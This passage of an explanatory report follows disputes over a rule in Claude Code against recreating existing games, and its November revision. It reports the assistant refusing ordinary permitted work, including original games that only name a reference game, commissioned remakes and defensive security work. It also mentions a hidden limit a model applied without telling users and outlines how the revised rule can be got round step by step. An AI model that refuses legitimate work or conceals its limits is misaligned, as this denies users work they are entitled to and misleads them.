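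If the rule was in the system prompt, it was also in every new session, which may be enough to explain the refusals there. Claude might have refused as soon as a request was large enough to reveal what the project was. The owner may also have mentioned the rule again.

The owner could test these explanations by copying the code into a new folder, without its history or any saved notes, and asking for a routine change without mentioning the rule. If Claude did the work there but refused in the old folder, the leftover text would be the likely cause. The owner said they would try to clear that text, but no result is known.

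Anthropic does not rewrite the notes on users' disks when it changes a rule. If the commenter was right, other developers could also have kept getting refusals based on the October wording after Anthropic had replaced it, and would have had to find and delete the notes to stop them.

### The support bot, the appeal and a dissenting comment

The owner also contacted Anthropic's support service. According to the owner, a support bot replied that the policy covered all customers without exception. If this referred to the usage policy, it was true but did not address the owner's argument that commissioned work did not infringe. Osmani had offered to look at refusals involving people's own work, which suggested more flexibility than the bot's reply did.

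Both of the owner's support tickets later went to human staff, and the owner filed an appeal. No outcome is known.

The owner asked Anthropic to aim the rule at real copyright infringement, because a blanket rule against games could not distinguish piracy from "commissioned professional work for a game's owner". This change would bring the rule closer to the usage policy, although Claude would still have to judge who was telling the truth. The owner also asked for a way for professionals to verify themselves.

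Anthropic already had a similar scheme for security work. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that people could apply for an exemption from the cyber safeguards through a "Cyber Use Case Form", though nobody knew how long approval took. Anthropic's changelog for 9 November mentions a Cyber Verification Program. A similar programme for games would be harder to run, because a security researcher can use one identity check for many jobs, but a developer would need to prove they had a licence for each game. Anthropic could approve established studios rather than individual projects, but that would leave out the hobbyists and one-person firms that are most likely to depend on Claude.

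One commenter on the issue defended the rule, arguing that unless the work was for the rights holders, it was no different from any other reverse-engineered port. This is a fair challenge, because "clients who own the games" could mean publishers that own the rights or hobbyists who own boxed copies, and buying a copy does not give the buyer the right to reproduce its map and artwork.

The comparison with a reverse-engineered port is less convincing, because a board wargame's rules are printed in a booklet and a programmer has no hidden code to recover. A version with new artwork and newly written instructions could also be lawful without the publisher's permission. The public account does not describe what the owner's projects took from the printed games, so it is unclear whether they were of this kind.

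The case is therefore good evidence that the rule stopped paid professional work, but weaker evidence that it stopped work the client was entitled to commission. A designer who wants a digital version of their own board game has a stronger complaint, and 3DM had reported worries about such cases.

### Refusals after naming a game

Other developers ran into the rule because of how they described their projects. ifeng Tech (2026) reported in *Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* that Claude Code could refuse a job when the user had mentioned an existing game only as a gameplay reference.

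Game developers routinely describe a new game by naming an existing one, because a title can replace pages of description. Antipov (2026), in *Капитуляция Anthropic*, gives the example of someone who wants a building and mining game like Minecraft. Claude might refuse even if that person planned to invent the characters, draw the levels and have new code written.

The October rule did not require such refusals, since it told Claude to build original games and games in a genre. The refusals probably came from its last clause, which told Claude not to accept a recreation even if the user called it original. A request for "an original game like Minecraft" names a specific game and uses the word "original", so a cautious model could easily mistake it for a disguised request for a copy.

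This kind of refusal affected far more people than the question of licensed remakes did. Few users have a contract to rebuild another company's game, but almost anyone planning a new game will compare it with one they have played.

### Blocks on security work and reverse engineering

Some of the complaints that autumn were about blocks that the game rule probably did not cause. The clearest examples are the anti-cheat code and the security review, both stopped by the cyber safeguards in October. Constantin treats these as a separate kind of block.

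Both tasks resemble hacking, though neither involves recreating a game. Anti-cheat software looks for programs that tamper with a game, so its code has to deal with the tricks those programs use. A security review looks for exploitable weaknesses, and an attacker would ask Claude many of the same questions. As a result, a check designed to catch attackers will sometimes block this defensive work too.

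Such mistakes were known months before the game rule. PiunikaWeb reported in April that Anthropic had acknowledged on its help page that the new protections might flag legitimate defensive work and vulnerability research. Tim Becker, one of the critics cited in the article, argued that the blocks mostly caught defenders, because real attackers run models on their own machines. A developer known as Theo reported that Claude Code returned an error when asked to analyse its own source code.

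Becker's argument also applies to games, though less strongly. Someone determined to copy a game can switch to another company's model more easily than a studio that has built its workflow around Claude Code. But many of the copies made that autumn were casual projects, and a refusal may be enough to make a casual user give up.

Refusals of reverse-engineering work are harder to attribute to one cause. On 2 November Tom's Hardware said it now had direct reports of such work being blocked, and that online complaints were growing. Working out how a program functions can be the first step in copying it or in breaking into it, so either the game-cloning rule or the cyber safeguards might apply. The rule as posted does not mention reverse engineering, and Claude agreed to help with it in the tests Öztürk described. The cyber safeguards are therefore the more likely cause where the work had nothing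 to do with copying a game. When the program is itself a commercial game, either restriction could have caused the refusal.

Park relayed a vaguer complaint from Mashable that the limits were hindering legitimate game developers in basic troubleshooting. Without the requests or Claude's replies, nobody can tell which restriction was responsible.

Users can often tell the two apart by what appears on the screen. When the cyber and biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flagged a request, Claude visibly fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to an Anthropic announcement that Willison (2026) quoted in June. By November, Claude Code had a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", which could make the program ask each time. In a refusal under the game rule, the same model replies and explains in its own words why it won't do the work, as it did for Conflict Simulations.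 Developers who included that reply in their reports made the cause much easier to identify.

The June announcement followed a dispute over a hidden restriction. Anthropic had disclosed in Fable 5's system card, a long technical document, that the model would limit its help with developing advanced language models and would not tell users when it did so. After an outcry, the company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make these limits visible too. Willison welcomed that change but thought dropping the restriction would be much better.

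### Osmani's second post and version 2.1.317

Osmani announced a change to the game rule at 05:17 UTC on 4 November (the evening of 3 November in California), judging by the number in the post's web address. The announcement came four and a half days after Osmani's first post and about a week after the rule is estimated to have appeared.

Osmani began the post by acknowledging that some users had found Claude Code "pushing back on game projects it should have just built", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The first post had described wrong refusals only as a possibility, so this was the first time Anthropic had publicly accepted that the rule had caused them. ifeng Tech reports that Osmani called the restriction itself too broad, which went further than blaming a few odd answers from the model.

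Ifeng Tech reported 48 minutes after the post that the change came in version 2.1.317 of Claude Code. According to its account, users can now name an existing game and have Claude draw on its mechanics for an original game of the same type. If they explicitly ask for a copy, Claude still declines but suggests making a game that offers a similar experience. Osmani also said that Anthropic would keep refining the restriction, and again asked developers to report when Claude wrongly refused to work on their own games.

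Antipov's headline calls this a capitulation, but according to the article, Claude is still supposed to refuse direct copies. Anthropic relaxed its limits on how people may describe an original game but kept the ban that had started the argument.

Neither ifeng Tech nor Antipov quotes the new instruction, so the comparison below is between the October text, as Parreno printed it, and descriptions of the November behaviour.

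| Situation | October text | November behaviour, as described |
|---|---|---|
| The user names a game to explain the mechanics of an original one | No mention | Claude builds the original game |
| The user asks for a copy of a specific game | "Don't build" it | Claude declines and suggests an original game |
| The user has a licence to remake the game | No exception | No mention |
| The user owns the existing game | No clear exception | Osmani asks to hear about wrong refusals |

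The second row is an improvement even for users who don't get what they asked for. If an instruction only forbids something, Claude has to decide what to do next and might simply stop. Under the revised rule, when a user asks for Tetris, Claude should offer to build a different falling-block game, and the user can accept, reject or adapt that offer.

It is unclear how different the new game has to be. Tom's Hardware describes the offer as an original game in the same genre, while ifeng Tech's phrase is closer to "a similar experience". A falling-block puzzle with new shapes and a new scoring system would fit both descriptions, but a game that feels exactly like Tetris would fit the second more easily than the first.

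The change also makes the rule easier to get around. Someone who wants a copy can ask for an original game and name the old one as the reference for its controls, then its scoring, then its levels. Claude still has to notice when the references add up to a recreation, but it now has permission to follow each one. The tradeoff seems reasonable, because many more people name games for innocent reasons than to copy them, and a game that borrows only the mechanics of another is often lawful.

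### Why the version number matters

Chasm had reported that the October rule came through a feature flag, but the announcement of the revision named a version of Claude Code. Anthropic may have moved the instruction into the program itself, which would fit Öztürk's report that version 2.1.314 already contained the rule. Or it may have kept the instruction on its servers and sent the new text only to recent versions.

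People who had not updated Claude Code might still have been working under the old rule. Those who update automatically would hardly have noticed a delay, but companies that hold all their staff on one tested version could have stayed on the October wording for weeks. Anyone comparing refusals after 4 November therefore needed to check first which version each came from.

Anthropic's changelog does not mention the game rule in any entry from 30 October to 10 November, including those for 3 and 4 November. The entries are otherwise detailed, and one for 30 October covers advice on when to print the numbers on a chart's axis in full. Customers who relied on the changelog would not have learned that the company had introduced, confirmed and loosened a restriction on what they could build.

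### Which complaints the revision answered

The revision was meant to help developers who had named a game to explain an idea. If Claude follows the new rule, it will no longer refuse them for doing so. Antipov cautions that Anthropic had only described how the model was supposed to behave, so nobody could say that wrong refusals had stopped. The October rule was also supposed to allow original games, but Claude refused some of them anyway. This rule has a better chance of working because it addresses the situation that caused the mistake.

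The revised rule helps Conflict Simulations much less. A client who wants a digital version of a wargame they own has no use for a different wargame about the same battle. Claude would suggest one politely, but Conflict Simulations would still lose the job. The owner proposed a verification process and an exception for work under contract, but the accounts of Osmani's post mention neither.

People working on their own existing games are somewhere in between. Osmani had twice asked to hear from them, so Anthropic evidently did not want to stop them. But it is unclear from accounts of the post how Claude should recognize an owner, and a developer whom Claude refuses still has to write to Anthropic and wait.

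The revision would not have helped with the anti-cheat code or the security review, because the cyber safeguards are separate from the game rule. Developers who had blamed every refusal that autumn on one crackdown may have expected Osmani's post to fix these as well. Anthropic was adjusting the safeguards in the same weeks, but in other ways. On 6 November, for example, it began requiring Claude to retry with a narrower request or tell the user when a safeguard stops one of its sub-agents, instead of doing the blocked work itself.

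### The setting added on 6 November

The same changelog entry introduced CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS, the setting that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags. It is an environment variable, a value that a user sets on their own machine and the program reads at startup.

No known source connects the setting to the game rule, and the entry does not mention games or prompt text. The setting may still have been a response to the rule, since Chasm had complained a week earlier that no setting would turn it off, and the opt-out Anthropic had described in May had unwanted side effects.

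The surrounding entries suggest a more ordinary reason for the separate flag switch. In the same release, Anthropic made a feature for long-running background tasks work without flags, for customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud or have turned off usage reporting. The switch fits that work well, and Anthropic could have planned it before anyone complained about games. Anthropic may still have released it sooner because of the dispute, but there is no evidence of this.

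Turning off flags also affects Claude Code's "auto mode", in which an automatic check decides whether Claude may take an action without asking the user. From 6 November, if flags were off and Anthropic's server could not check an action, the program asked the user or refused, instead of falling back on its built-in check, unless the user changed another setting. Someone who turned off flags to avoid two sentences about games might therefore have to approve many more commands by hand.

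The setting might not remove the game rule. It should work if the text still arrives through tengu_heron_brook, but if version 2.1.317 has the revised rule built in, turning off flags would not remove it. No published test shows which is the case.

### The rule in December 2026

Antipov's article of 6 November is the latest known report on the rule. As of 5 December, Anthropic is not known to have withdrawn the rule, published its wording or announced a further revision, although Osmani had said that the adjustments would continue. The rule most likely remains in force in its November form, but this is inferred from a month without news. Anthropic changes prompt text without a changelog entry, so it could have altered or removed the rule since.

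On 9 November, Anthropic added a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, to Claude Code and made it the default for people using the Fable line. Osmani's first post and ifeng Tech's account of the second both tie the rule to Opus 5.5. No known report shows whether Anthropic extended the rule to Fable 5.2. Öztürk had written that the company could switch the rule on for every model in the program, so extending it would apparently have been easy.

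If the rule still covers only Opus 5.5, a developer who meets a refusal could switch to another model in the same project. An older model is a less attractive choice than it was in October, because Anthropic scheduled the removal of fast mode, which runs a model faster, from Opus 4.8 for 30 November and advised people who wanted to keep the speed to move to Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is the more natural alternative, and giving it the same request as Opus 5.5 would be a useful first test of which models the rule now covers. If both refused, the result would be harder to interpret, since Fable 5.2 might decline because of its training rather than the rule.
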